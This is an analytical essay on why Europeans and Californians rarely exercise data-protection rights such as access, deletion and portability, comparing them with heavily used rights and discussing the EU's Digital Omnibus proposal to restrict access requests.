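Many problems arise before a person can send a request. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined the request procedures of 250 registered brokers. At 43% of them, people could not exercise all the rights the law grants. At 64%, at least one design feature, such as having to enter the same details in several forms, made the process substantially harder. Experiments that count only the requests researchers managed to send leave out the worst of these cases. The deletion study, for instance, had to drop 45 brokers that gave no way to submit a deletion request.

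California has since opened a website where residents can send one deletion request to every registered broker. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, and as of mid-November it was too early to tell how well they were doing so.

### Proving who is asking

Before the shop sends Marta her file, it has to check that the request came from her. A stricter check stops more impostors but also turns away more people entitled to an answer. If a former partner can get the file by writing from a plausible email address, the right of access becomes a way to steal data. But if the shop insists on a copy of her passport, Marta may decide that the file is not worth the trouble.

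The GDPR does not prescribe a method for verifying a requester's identity. A controller may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who someone is, and the EDPB expects it to be able to justify any document it demands. Companies have made very different choices. Birrell and colleagues found estimates ranging from 10% to 71% for the share that ask for a national identity card.

Weak identity checks can let impostors obtain personal data. Birrell and colleagues describe three experiments in which researchers used publicly available information to pose as someone else. They obtained personal data from 10 of 14 organisations in one, 15 of 55 in another and 60 of 150 in the third. When researchers later repeated one such attack, about half of the organisations that had disclosed data did so again. In Syrmoudis and colleagues' portability test, 31 of the 135 services that sent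 an export made no identity check at all. Most of these sent the data in reply to the first email.

Strict identity checks can lead people to hand over sensitive data and get nothing in return. In the Californian access study, 45 brokers asked for sensitive proof, such as a social security number, an identity document or a selfie. The researcher supplied it, and 16 of the 45 never answered. Of six brokers that asked for the full social security number, four received it and sent nothing back.

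Brokers also check identity by comparing what a person tells them with the data they already hold. A person cannot pass this check if the broker has no data about them, or only wrong data. People may have to give a broker new details to find out whether it holds anything about them.

Companies with user accounts have a better way to check identity, because customers can log in without revealing anything new. Popular services in the portability test used more identity checks and still gave fuller exports, and 52 of the 135 exports came as downloads from the service itself. But logins don't help people whom a company tracks without an account. In another study, researchers offered only their IP address (the number that identifies a device's internet connection) as proof of identity, and every company refused.

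How strict an identity check should be depends on what an impostor could do. A false access request can expose someone's private life, and a false deletion request can destroy their records. A false request to stop selling someone's data does them little harm, so California forbids brokers from verifying identity for these opt-outs. In the 2025 test, 22% of brokers verified it anyway.

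## Why do most people never ask?

Most people who know about their GDPR rights have never used them, so ignorance can only partly explain why the rights go unused. A better explanation for the right of access is that few people suspect a problem with their data, and those who suspect one have to work for an answer that is often poor. Data portability goes unused mainly because people have nowhere useful to take their data.

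### Ignorance of the right

Ignorance does not seem to be the main reason people leave their rights unused. *Consumer perspectives on information privacy following the implementation of the GDPR* (Presthus and Sørum, 2019) surveyed 327 Norwegians, four-fifths of them students. About 62% said they had heard of the GDPR and knew what it meant, and the questionnaire explained each right before asking about it. Only 7% had used the right of access, while 60% said they might. The sample does not represent Norway, but it leans towards well-informed people, who should have used the right more if lack of knowledge were the main obstacle.

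In *Five years with the GDPR*, Presthus and Sørum (2024) compared four Norwegian surveys with 1,293 respondents in total. Knowledge of the law was high, but most respondents did little to protect their privacy, and the answers hardly changed over five years.

Surveys can also make people look better informed than they are. *Data Protection or Data Frustration?* (Strycharz, Ausloos and Helberger, 2020) surveyed a representative sample of 1,288 Dutch adults. It found that 79% had heard of the GDPR, but 83% had taken none of seven listed steps to exercise their rights. Respondents also had to pick out their legal rights from a list that included four invented ones. More people picked an invented right to know which country their data are stored in (70%) than the real right of access (66%). Only 40% recognised the right to data portability, and 16% the protection against automated decisions.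 Ignorance is therefore a more plausible explanation for why people don't use these two rights than for why they don't use the right of access.

Teaching people about a right is fairly easy. Potter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 80% of American and 64% of British participants said their understanding was "extremely clear" after watching a short video about automated decisions. It is much less certain that such a video would lead anyone to send a request.

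### Problems that people do not notice

Someone can know about a right and still see no occasion to use it. Sociologists of law studied this problem long before the GDPR. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. In *naming*, a person recognises that an experience has harmed them. In *blaming*, they hold someone else responsible and believe that something could be done about it. In *claiming*, they take the grievance to that party and ask for a remedy. If the other party refuses, there is a dispute.

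Felstiner and colleagues give the example of asbestosis, a lung disease common among shipyard workers who installed insulation. For years the workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when they came to see this as a problem. Felstiner and colleagues argue that most potential disputes end at these early steps, because people do not notice the harm, do not think anyone is to blame, or complain to their friends rather than to the person responsible.

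Marta's refused instalment plan could end the same way. Suppose a wrong entry in her file caused it. She would first have to see the refusal as more than a minor disappointment, then suspect the shop's data rather than her own finances, and then write to the shop. The right of access could help her find the error, but she has no reason to request the file until she suspects one. This may explain why the best-known users of the right, such as the Uber drivers, already had a grievance when they asked.

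Not noticing a problem also limits how much better procedures can help. Felstiner and colleagues warned that reforms such as waiving court costs mostly help people who have already turned their experience into a claim. Free access requests and complaints to an authority likewise help only those who have noticed something wrong.

The paper that proposed the three steps did not measure how many people drop out at each one. It noted that this would be hard to do, because asking workers about their symptoms can itself make them notice an illness. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles that use or cite the framework, found that the process also depends heavily on institutions, politics, culture and the people with whom someone discusses the problem. A trade union or campaign group might therefore recognise a problem that each of its members would have overlooked.

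### What a request costs and what it is worth

Suppose that Marta does suspect an error. In a simple model, she asks for her file when

*q* × *B* > *c*

where *q* is her estimate of the chance of a full answer, *B* is what a full answer is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of asking. The cost includes the time she spends finding the right address, proving who she is and sending reminders, as well as the nuisance of waiting. Dividing both sides by *q* shows that the answer has to be worth more than *c*/*q*. The table gives this break-even value for two costs and two chances of success.

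| Cost of asking | Break-even value if *q* = 0.7 | Break-even value if *q* = 0.165 |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €29 | €121 |
| €5 | €7 | €30 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *B* or *c* in euros. The higher *q* is close to the share of services that sent any export on time in the German portability test. The lower *q* is the share of satisfactory answers in noyb's cases, which are not typical.

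When asking costs €20, anyone who values the answer at between €29 and €121 would ask if they expected good answers but not if they expected bad ones. Poor answers therefore discourage later requests, at least among people who have received or heard about them. Controllers that receive few requests also tend to comply less well, so low use and poor answers can reinforce each other.

The model is crude, because an incomplete answer may still be worth something and most people have never made a request from which they could estimate *q*. Its three parts can still be compared with what people say and do.

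In the Dutch survey, people who thought the rights were effective were more motivated to use them. The correlation was 0.23, so belief in the rights accounts for about 5% of the differences in motivation (0.23 squared). Even this may be too high, since some people give high ratings to everything in a survey. The Norwegian respondents valued their rights but doubted that they were feasible, which is consistent with the Dutch result but doesn't show how large the effect is.

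*Effort.* In the Dutch results, people on average rated refusing cookies as less effective than the right of access (4.06 against 4.47) but were more motivated to do it (4.01 against 3.31). Refusing cookies usually takes a click or two on a banner already on the screen, whereas access requests require finding out whom to ask and how. Birrell and colleagues report that people who tried to make them found the process confusing and frustrating. Slow replies add to the burden. A legal practitioner told a European Commission expert group that public bodies were taking longer to answer, though this was an impression from one person's practice.

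But effort does not explain everything. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found the access process satisfactory at nearly all the major online services it examined. If effort were the only obstacle, most users of those services would presumably have asked for their data. Potter and colleagues also cite interviews in which developers said that companies with online request portals received no more requests than companies without them. In another study, 75% of participants found a new tool for exercising their rights helpful, but only 37% were willing to use it.

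People put more effort into managing their data when the data matter more to them. Potter and colleagues found that some customers of genetic testing companies downloaded their data for safekeeping, followed changes to the privacy policy and were ready to delete everything if a problem arose. Some parents read the privacy policies of smart-home devices because they worried about their children's safety. People are unlikely to make this kind of effort for data that matter little to them, such as a shop's record of their coat size.

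People can't easily judge what an answer is worth before they receive it. In the studies that Birrell and colleagues reviewed, many people found the data they received incomprehensible or useless. Others were shocked by how detailed the data were, and users of a Facebook transparency page changed their attitudes after seeing the page. People who have never seen such a file may therefore underestimate *B*, although those who expect an incomprehensible data dump will often be right.

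### Trust, indifference and the privacy paradox

Potter and colleagues sorted the reasons for not wanting data rights into four groups: trust in the company, indifference, fatigue, and fear or a poor understanding of the benefits. Their review shows that people have all of these reasons, but not how common each is.

Trust can explain why satisfied customers do not ask, but it cannot explain the Dutch results. Few people there had used their rights against companies and social media, even though these ranked close to last or last for trust in the safe handling of data. Distrust can also discourage requests, as some people in the review doubted that a company would delete their data if they asked. In the model, trust lowers *B* because there seems to be less to find out, while distrust lowers *q*.

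Few people seem to be outright indifferent. The Norwegian survey offered "I do not care" as an answer, and only about 2% chose it for access and 4% for portability. Some may have been embarrassed to admit it, and another 23% said they would most likely never use the right of access. Indifference can also come from a mistaken belief. One person in the review saw no need to have data erased, reasoning that Facebook could not know much because its advertisements were so badly targeted. Advertisements are a poor guide to what data a company holds, and this person could have checked with an access request.

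People may also avoid asking because they fear the answer. Potter and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt less at risk after seeing the data they had shared, but more at risk when they also saw what the company had inferred about them.

Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behaviour the *privacy paradox*. One example is the people who said they would "definitely" use the right to erasure and then did not. Presthus and Sørum cite another, a study in which 74% of people signing up for a social network skipped its privacy policy. Some commentators conclude that people do not really care about privacy.

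The American legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects this conclusion in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*. He argues that attitudes and behaviour concern different things. Someone can care about privacy in general and still accept a particular trade with an immediate benefit and a vague risk. The model gives another reason to doubt that inaction shows indifference. A person who would pay €100 to know what a company holds should not spend €20 worth of effort on a 16.5% chance of finding out.

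### Fatigue and the limits of managing one's own privacy

Solove objects more generally that people cannot protect their privacy by exercising rights one company at a time, an approach he calls privacy self-management. His argument has three parts.

The first reason is time. Solove writes, "Privacy rights do not scale." Hundreds or even thousands of organisations hold data about a typical person, who would have to ask each one repeatedly because the data keep changing. He cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take more than 200 hours a year. At the model's illustrative €20 per request, asking 300 organisations just once would cost €6,000.

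People also lack the expertise to judge what to permit, even with unlimited time, because the harm depends on how companies will later combine and analyse the data. An ordinary photo, for example, reveals more now than it once did, because software can identify the people in it and the file may record where it was taken.

There is good evidence that privacy decisions tire people. Potter and colleagues found that some people would rather delegate their rights to a tool or another person, and that some thought even simplified online tools took too much time. One said, "I have better things to do with my time". In the Dutch survey, 590 people who disliked the GDPR gave 627 reasons, and about one in eight was that it was inconvenient, that it was everywhere or that there was too much information about it. But these complaints are mostly about notices and consent forms. Few people have sent an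 access request, so few can be tired of sending them, though cookie banners may have put people off dealing with privacy at all.

Solove's argument about time explains why nobody can exercise every right against every company, but not why most people have never sent a single access request. He accepts that rights are occasionally useful and that having to answer requests can make companies learn what data they hold. Strycharz and colleagues describe many of the GDPR's rights as a fail-safe for when a company neglects its other obligations, and a fail-safe can be valuable even if people rarely use it.

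The third part of the argument is that some harm is collective. In Solove's example, based on the murder mystery game Clue (Cluedo in Europe), a company's files mark Colonel Mustard as guilty and every other suspect as innocent. Mustard has his entry deleted, but anyone who reads the remaining files can still work out that he did it. Similarly, if Marta had her order history erased, the shop could still estimate her credit risk from customers who resemble her. Seeing her own file would not show her how the estimate works, because it depends on everyone's data.

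People who recognised this would have good reason to prefer state action to individual requests. The Dutch respondents considered the government and the data protection authority more responsible than themselves for protecting privacy. But they were not asked why, and collective harm is not among the reasons that Potter and colleagues list. Collective harm is probably a better explanation for why many requests would achieve little than for why people do not send them.

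Solove wants to keep individual rights but rely more on standing duties, such as outside audits of the accuracy of credit reports. One drawback, as he had already pointed out in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), is that rules protecting people from their own choices also take those choices away.

### Friction that companies could remove

One reply to Solove is that asking takes so much effort partly because of how companies design their websites and procedures. A company that can sell a coat in two clicks could presumably make requesting a file just as simple. If so, the burden is not inherent in individual rights.

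*Privy* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that software can reduce this burden. It presents a browser assistant, based on a large language model, that reads a website's privacy policy and lists the rights it offers. When the user picks one, the assistant provides a link, drafts an email or highlights the buttons to click, one at a time. In tests on 14 websites, it completed 96.3% of the tasks, in 3.2 steps on average.

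In the model, a tool that cut the cost of asking from €20 to €5 would lower the break-even value from €121 to €30, even if answers remained poor. That is almost the same as the €29 needed when asking costs €20 and answers are good. But the assistant cannot make a company send complete data. Sun and colleagues tested it with only 15 people, who said it helped them with privacy tasks, which doesn't show that they would have started such tasks on their own.

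*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) describes two experiments on how far the design of cookie banners can change people's choices. In the first, some designs steered people towards agreeing, but this made little difference because many participants agreed to everything. In the second, some designs steered people towards refusing instead, and about ten times as many people changed their choices from one design to another. The researchers suspect that years of banners had trained people to agree automatically. This counts against treating a click on "agree" as proof that someone does not value privacy.

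Defaults probably have an even stronger effect, because people tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* (2025) therefore argues that a law meant to protect privacy should allow tracking only if people actively agree to it. The equivalent for the right of access would be to send people their data without waiting for a request.

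Solove describes an American study in which patients received their doctors' notes automatically. Almost all of them were enthusiastic, and nearly 80% said reading the notes helped them take their medicine more regularly and follow their doctors' advice. None of the doctors chose to stop sharing notes when the study ended. The study shows that people can benefit from data that many of them would never have requested, although the patients reported these benefits themselves and medical notes matter more than most company files. In other research that Potter and colleagues cite, only 24% of patients knew they could access their health information.

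Information can change behaviour too, though less predictably. Potter and colleagues describe an experiment in which fewer people shared personal data with an app after a reminder of their GDPR rights. Other studies found that people given more control over their data disclosed more, perhaps because they felt safer. Tools that engage users can also lose their effect with repeated use.

Most of these experiments presented people with a choice or a document. An access request is harder to encourage this way because the person has to think of making one first. Making requests easier would help those who already want to ask, but automatic delivery is the only change here that would also reach people who suspect nothing.

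### Why the explanations differ for portability and access

In bidt's representative survey of Germans, a quarter of respondents wanted to leave or replace an online service they used but had not done so. They wanted to leave mainly because they worried about privacy and distrusted the provider. The main obstacles were the possible loss of contacts, data and content, followed by little knowledge of alternatives and little experience of switching. Respondents tended to agree that portability would make switching easier and that they would use it, though people usually overestimate their later use when asked such questions.

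*The Right to Data Portability* (Kuebler-Wachendorff, Luzsa and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller survey that measured these obstacles among 227 German internet users, mostly students. 52% named not knowing a comparable service as an obstacle to switching, 32% named a lack of experience with switching, and 22% named the fear that it would be complicated or lose data. About 66% of all participants said that being unable to take their data with them was a major obstacle.

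In 2020, a portable file could not remove this obstacle because most services had no import function. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024) followed well over 100 services from 2020 to 2022 and found that import options and the range of exported data had stagnated. Only 16% of the services provided a compliant export in all three years. The Data Transfer Project, the largest attempt to connect services directly, launched its first full version in March 2023, but few companies had joined by 2024.

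Even a perfect import would leave some things behind. Solove notes that someone who moves their posts from Facebook to a rival cannot bring their friends along. For many people, a portable file is therefore close to worthless, and a simpler request or a faster answer would not make it worth asking for. The surveys fit this explanation. In Norway, 36% said they would most likely never use portability, compared with 23% for access, and the Dutch respondents rated portability lowest of nine rights for both effectiveness and their motivation to use it. Ignorance of the right is also an obstacle, but people who learned about it from a publicity campaign would mostly be learning about a file they could not use.

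The right of access differs from portability because the file can be valuable in itself, as evidence of an error or of what a company has inferred. About two-thirds of people know of the right, and few say they do not care about it, but most have no particular reason to suspect one company among hundreds. Those who do must weigh it against the effort of asking and the likelihood of an incomplete reply. Better answers and simpler procedures should therefore lead more people with a grievance to request their data, while portability is unlikely to become common until other services accept the data.

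## Which digital rights are heavily used, and what is different about them?

People use a digital right in large numbers when a screen prompts them to choose, when a new provider handles the request for them, or when they can see the harm and know who can end it. Most GDPR requests have none of these advantages. But a few people have achieved a lot with the right of access, usually in a dispute with the company whose data they requested. In 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse some of those requests.

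| Case | What a person has to do | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a Google search result | Fill in a web form | A visible personal harm and one company to ask |
| Moving a phone number | Sign up with a new operator | The new operator arranges the transfer |
| Browser opt-out signal | Turn on a setting once | The browser tells every website |
| California's deletion site | Submit one request | The request goes to every registered data broker |
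| Consent screens under the Digital Markets Act | Click a button | The screen appears by itself |

### A damaging search result

In May 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that people can ask a search engine to stop showing certain links when someone searches for their name, though the pages themselves stay online. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had brought the case because searches for his name still led to 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. The ruling covers results that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, and the search engine must weigh each request against the public's interest in finding the information.

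Google opened a web form at the end of that month and received about 12,000 requests on the first day. By September 2019 it had received about 845,000 requests covering 3.3 million links, and had removed about 45% of those links. The number of requests has since passed a million.

Even if each of the 845,000 delisting requests had come from a different person, fewer than 0.2% of Europeans would have made one, whereas 18% said in 2019 that they had used the right of access. Researchers at Google also found that just 1,000 requesters had sent 16% of the delisting requests in the first five years. Delisting looks heavily used because few people have a damaging result under their name, and many of those who do seem to ask for it to be delisted. Nobody has counted the people with such results, so the share who ask is unknown, but 12,000 requests in a day suggest that many had been waiting for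 the chance.

Someone who searches for their own name sees the unwanted results at once and knows which company to ask. They can also search again to check whether the company removed them, while most access requests leave people no way to check the response. Google handles about nine in ten searches in Europe, so a single request to Google can remove most of the harm.

### A new provider that does the work

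Since 2003, EU law has required phone companies to let customers keep their number when they switch. In recent years, customers in Spain, which has just under 50 million people, have moved more than half a million mobile numbers in a typical month. That is over six million a year, or about one for every eight residents, although some people move more than once.

Few of these customers would describe themselves as exercising a right. They sign up for a cheaper contract, and the new operator asks whether they want to keep their number. Under current EU rules, the new operator leads the process and must normally activate the number within one working day. It also has an incentive to be quick, because it gains a paying customer.

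Under the GDPR's right to data portability, by contrast, no rival shop has to accept Marta's file. A phone number is also much easier to transfer than a purchase history, because every operator uses numbers in the same way.

### One request for many companies

Solove objected that people don't have time to exercise individual rights against hundreds of companies. A browser signal avoids this problem by sending the same message to every website a person visits. The first widely known version, Do Not Track, appeared around 2010 and failed because most websites ignored it and almost no law required them to honor it.

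Its successor, Global Privacy Control, uses almost the same technique, but California treats the signal as a valid legal request to stop selling a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general, partly because it had ignored the signal. The project's backers say it has tens of millions of users, but some browsers switch it on by default, so the number partly reflects people's choice of browser. From January 2027, California will require every browser to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

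The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would similarly have required websites to respect a choice that people make once in their browser, and to wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states rejected the idea in October 2026. Germany and France had warned that it could harm European business. The member states would instead let websites use cookies without consent for more purposes, such as measuring their audience, and would bar them from repeating a question for four months after a person has answered it. People would see fewer banners, but partly because websites would need their permission less often.

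California's deletion website also lets people make a single request, which covers many data brokers whose names they rarely know. In the earlier model, 543 separate requests, at an illustrative €20 each in time and trouble, would cost a person €10,860. The single request takes about as much effort as one of those. The state also checks that the person lives in California, so brokers have no reason to demand a passport.

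A broker must collect new requests at least every 45 days, and it risks a fine of $200 a day for each one it fails to carry out. If it ignored 10,000 requests for ten days, the fine could reach $20 million. Ignoring requests is therefore risky even if the people who made them would never complain. But it is still too early to tell whether brokers delete the data, so for now the website is better evidence that a state can remove the effort of making requests than that the requests work.

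### What the Digital Markets Act changed

The Digital Markets Act applies to seven "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. They are Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft. Since March 2024 they have had to meet obligations that the European Commission enforces. These include a prompted choice and a stronger form of data portability, and people have responded to the two very differently.

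Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may not combine a person's data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services unless the person agrees. Most gatekeepers therefore had to show users a consent screen. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published in April with the European Commission's first review of the Act, reports that more than 45% of users withhold consent at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% do in some situations.

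The Commission does not name the companies or give an average, and the phrase "for some gatekeepers" implies that refusals are rarer at others. Even so, these rates are far higher than those for any GDPR request that people have to start themselves. People see the choice on a screen and can answer on the spot. In the formula *k* × *w* × *a*, this brings *k* (knowing) and *a* (asking) close to 1 for everyone who sees the screen, so the result depends mostly on *w*, the share who want to refuse. The high refusal rates are also evidence against the view that people who never send requests do not care about their data.

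A company can still undermine the choice by how it designs the screen. Meta at first required Facebook and Instagram users either to accept the combination of their data or to pay for a subscription. The Commission ruled in April 2025 that this broke the Act, and Meta appealed. Since the end of January 2026, Meta has also offered a free version with less personalised advertising. The Commission had not yet measured how many people chose it.

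Choice screens on phones are further evidence that prompts work. Apple and Alphabet must now show people a list of browsers in random order instead of simply installing their own. According to the Commission, the small browser Aloha reported a 250% rise in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures, and a small browser can grow by 250% without taking much of the market. Apple's first screen had faults, which the company corrected after the Commission opened an investigation.

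The Act's portability rule is stronger than Article 20 of the GDPR. Gatekeepers must provide data free of charge, continuously and in real time, and a user can authorise another company to collect the data. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says that more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built the new portability tools into their services. One of them, Fabric, helps people collect their data from several platforms and share selected parts with other apps and AI assistants.

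But according to the staff document, only "thousands" of people use the tools to download their data. A platform normally falls under the Act if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and even 10,000 people would be about 0.02% of that number. The count must leave out many ordinary downloads, since Google alone has reported millions of exports a month worldwide. Still, the low figure suggests that 40 recipients are not enough if most people have never heard of them or have no use for what they offer.

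Data transfers may be used more when they are part of switching products. Apple and Alphabet are developing a tool to move messages, photos and passwords between iPhones and Android phones, and released a test version in December 2025. Apple also lets people move their history and passwords from Safari to any other browser on the device. As when someone moves a phone number to a new carrier, the person has already decided to switch and the new product is ready to receive the data. The Commission has not published figures for either tool.

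Rights that depend on a request can produce disappointing results even when the people using them are experts with money at stake. The Act lets software developers ask for access to features of a gatekeeper's operating system. Apple received 102 such requests between May and December 2025, and its compliance report lists solutions for 22. Microsoft released seven solutions. Alphabet had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. These figures are not failure rates, because some requests may have been unjustified or still in progress. But small businesses told the Commission that invoking the right took significant resources, and individuals say much the same about access requests.

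### Access requests as leverage

The right of access has had its largest effects when someone used it to win an argument. In 2011 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked Facebook for his data and received a file of about 1,200 pages, including messages he thought he had deleted. He filed 22 complaints with the Irish data protection authority, which supervised Facebook's European company, and published what he found. Tens of thousands of other people then asked for their own files.

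After an audit by the Irish authority, Facebook switched off its facial recognition feature in Europe in 2012 and gave people more data through its download tool. Schrems's file thus led to changes for a very large number of users. Schrems, who also founded noyb, later brought the complaints that led the Court of Justice to strike down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. Those complaints concerned American surveillance and did not depend on his file, so they are better evidence of what a persistent litigant can achieve than of what an access request can.

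The Uber and Ola drivers wanted to know how software determined which rides they were offered, what they earned and whether they could keep working. They worked in Britain but sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had their European headquarters. A drivers' union supported them, and part of the plan was to pool the data so that drivers could bargain with better information.

Uber argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted the data for something other than checking whether Uber processed it lawfully. The first court rejected this argument in 2021, holding that people need not give a reason for a request and that a request is not abusive just because the person has another interest in the data. It still refused much of what the drivers wanted, partly because it found their requests too vague. The appeal court reversed most of those refusals in 2023 and did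 not accept that trade secrets justified withholding the information.

The drivers did not get the data straight away after winning. In October 2023 a court held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties because it had not given deactivated drivers the explanation it owed them. The drivers needed a union, lawyers and more than three years. Few people would go to this effort over a shop's order history, but the drivers depended on the app for their income.

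People also use access requests in smaller disputes. An employee who believes they are owed overtime pay can ask for the record of their working hours. A patient can ask for medical records before deciding whether to sue a dentist. In much of Europe, parties have little power to demand documents from each other before a trial, so an access request may be the only cheap way to find out whether there is a case.

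### Can a rarely used right justify itself?

A right that hardly anyone uses can be worth keeping if a few requests benefit many other people. Let *s* be the chance that a request exposes a harmful practice and leads to its end, *M* the number of people the practice affects, and *d* the average gain to each of them. The expected benefit to others from one request is then

*s* × *M* × *d*

Suppose that only one request in 100,000 has this effect, but each one that does saves ten million people €1 each. The average request is then worth €100 to other people, on top of any value to the sender. These numbers are invented to illustrate how requests can be valuable even if almost none succeed, when a company treats millions of people in the same way.

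The calculation also suggests that people will make too few requests. Marta weighs the effort against what the answer is worth to her, and has no reason to count the benefit to strangers. A union or campaign group does count that benefit, which may be why such groups have backed so many of the successful cases.

The argument has limits because *s* depends on someone understanding the file, publishing what it reveals or going to court, and the company then changing its practice for everyone. An order that covers six drivers helps other drivers only if the company extends it to them or they can rely on the ruling. Most requests never get this far, and all of them cost the company something to answer.

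Low uptake is a more serious objection to the right to data portability than to the right of access. If a customer moves her wish list to a rival shop, she is the main person to benefit. Others gain only if enough people switch to put pressure on the old shop, which can't happen when few people use the right.

### The plan to restrict access requests

The Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would allow a company to refuse an access request, or charge for it, if a person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The company would still have to prove abuse, but to a lower standard. A legal commentary on Mondaq called the practical effect speculative, because the text requires abuse as well as a purpose other than data protection, and its examples describe fairly extreme conduct. A cautious court might therefore read the change narrowly, but an employer could still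 refuse a request before any court ruled on it and leave the worker to find a lawyer.

Supporters of the change point to abuse and cost. Some people send a request hoping the company will make a mistake, then demand compensation. Others offer to withdraw a request in return for money. In one German case, *Brillen Rottler*, a man subscribed to an optician's newsletter, asked for his data less than two weeks later, and claimed €1,000 when the optician refused. Employers also complain that former staff send very broad requests to pressure them during settlement talks. Turki reports the Commission's estimate that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers much more than access requests.

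noyb replies that companies break the rules far more often than people abuse them, and points to the 121 requests from its own cases. In its survey, more than 70% of data protection officers working in companies said that people's requests did not create a significant workload. That is useful evidence because these officers see the requests and work for the companies that receive them. It does not rule out a heavy burden on a minority, though, and some officers may defend the rules on which their profession depends. The finding fits the small number of requests that most controllers reported to the authorities.

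Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, took four workplace cases that had ended in a worker's victory or action by a regulator and asked what would have happened under the proposed rules. They concluded that Uber could have resisted the drivers' requests more easily by pointing to their employment dispute.

Uber would also have had a stronger defence of its automated deactivations. If a person could have made the decision just as well, a court can currently treat that as evidence that automation was not necessary. Under the proposal, that evidence would no longer be enough by itself. The study is a legal argument about four cases chosen because the workers' side had won, so it can show what workers might lose but not how often. It is also based on the Commission's original wording, which the member states have since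 changed.

The Court of Justice had already dealt with much of this. In October 2023, in *FT v DW*, it ruled that a dental patient was entitled to a first free copy of his records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a possible malpractice claim. In January 2025 it considered the case of a man who had sent the Austrian data protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. It held that the number alone did not make them excessive, and that the authority had to show an abusive intention. In September 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the Court, proposed a similar test for companies in *Brillen Rottler*. In his view even a first request could be excessive, but a history of compensation claims would not prove that it was.

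These cases show the difference between a person's purpose and their conduct. The patient had a purpose unrelated to data protection but did nothing dishonest. Someone who provokes a refusal in order to claim compensation is not really interested in the data. A rule against abusive conduct could stop the false claims with much less harm than a rule about purpose, which would also affect the patient, the drivers and many of the other people whose requests are most likely to benefit the public.

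The member states moved towards the second kind of rule. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), the government chairing the talks opposed a lower burden of proof for companies, saying it would affect people's rights and did not match the Court's latest rulings. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, dropped the purpose test. It would let a company refuse a request if the company can demonstrate "an abusive intention", and would apply the same test to complaints sent to authorities.

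The draft may still cause trouble for litigants. Its preamble lists a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse. A worker who asks for a record of unpaid hours wants to win a case, not disrupt it, but an employer could try to argue that the request is abusive. Much would depend on the judges, because a preamble guides how courts read a law but does not create a rule.

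Other parts of the package would affect how people use their rights. The June draft would exempt some small, low-risk businesses, such as a craftsman with a few clients, from telling people things they can be assumed to know. Companies would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it was likely to pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The member states' first draft had already appeared to drop the Commission's changes to automated decisions, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

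The most disputed change would let companies train AI systems on personal data without asking for consent. The member states would allow this on the basis of the companies' legitimate interests, although people could object. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the safeguards add nothing to existing law. Rudl describes the legal basis as shaky. If companies that would otherwise have asked for consent rely on this rule instead, people will have to object on their own initiative rather than respond to a prompt. The evidence so far suggests that far fewer people would then refuse, whatever they thought of the practice.

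The member states adopted their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Consumer groups and business still disagree strongly. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks lawmakers in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* to reject any restriction on access and to keep the browser signal. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business confederation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states are retreating from simplification.

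The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. A separate omnibus law that delays some of the EU's AI rules has moved faster. Until the GDPR changes, a company cannot refuse an access request just because the person wants to use the answer against it.

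## Why is the GDPR enforced so unevenly?

Ireland accounts for more than half of all GDPR fines by value, mainly because most of the largest technology companies run their European business from there. In 2022, the German authorities issued 3,261 corrective decisions (warnings, reprimands, fines or orders to change something), while the Dutch authority issued 17. Location does not explain this gap, and differences in staff and in the number of complaints explain little of it. National procedure and the authorities' own priorities seem to matter more, although no one can separate their effects using the published figures.

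### How a complaint crosses a border

Suppose Marta lives in Vienna and wants to complain about a social network whose European head office is in Dublin. The Austrian data protection authority handles purely Austrian cases alone. But when a company handles the data of people in several countries, a GDPR procedure called the one-stop shop lets it deal mainly with one authority instead of 27.

1. Marta complains to the Austrian authority. It checks that it can accept the complaint and identifies the lead authority, which is the one in the country of the company's main EU establishment. Here that is Ireland.
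2. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. Those authorities have four weeks to object. If none does, the draft binds them all.
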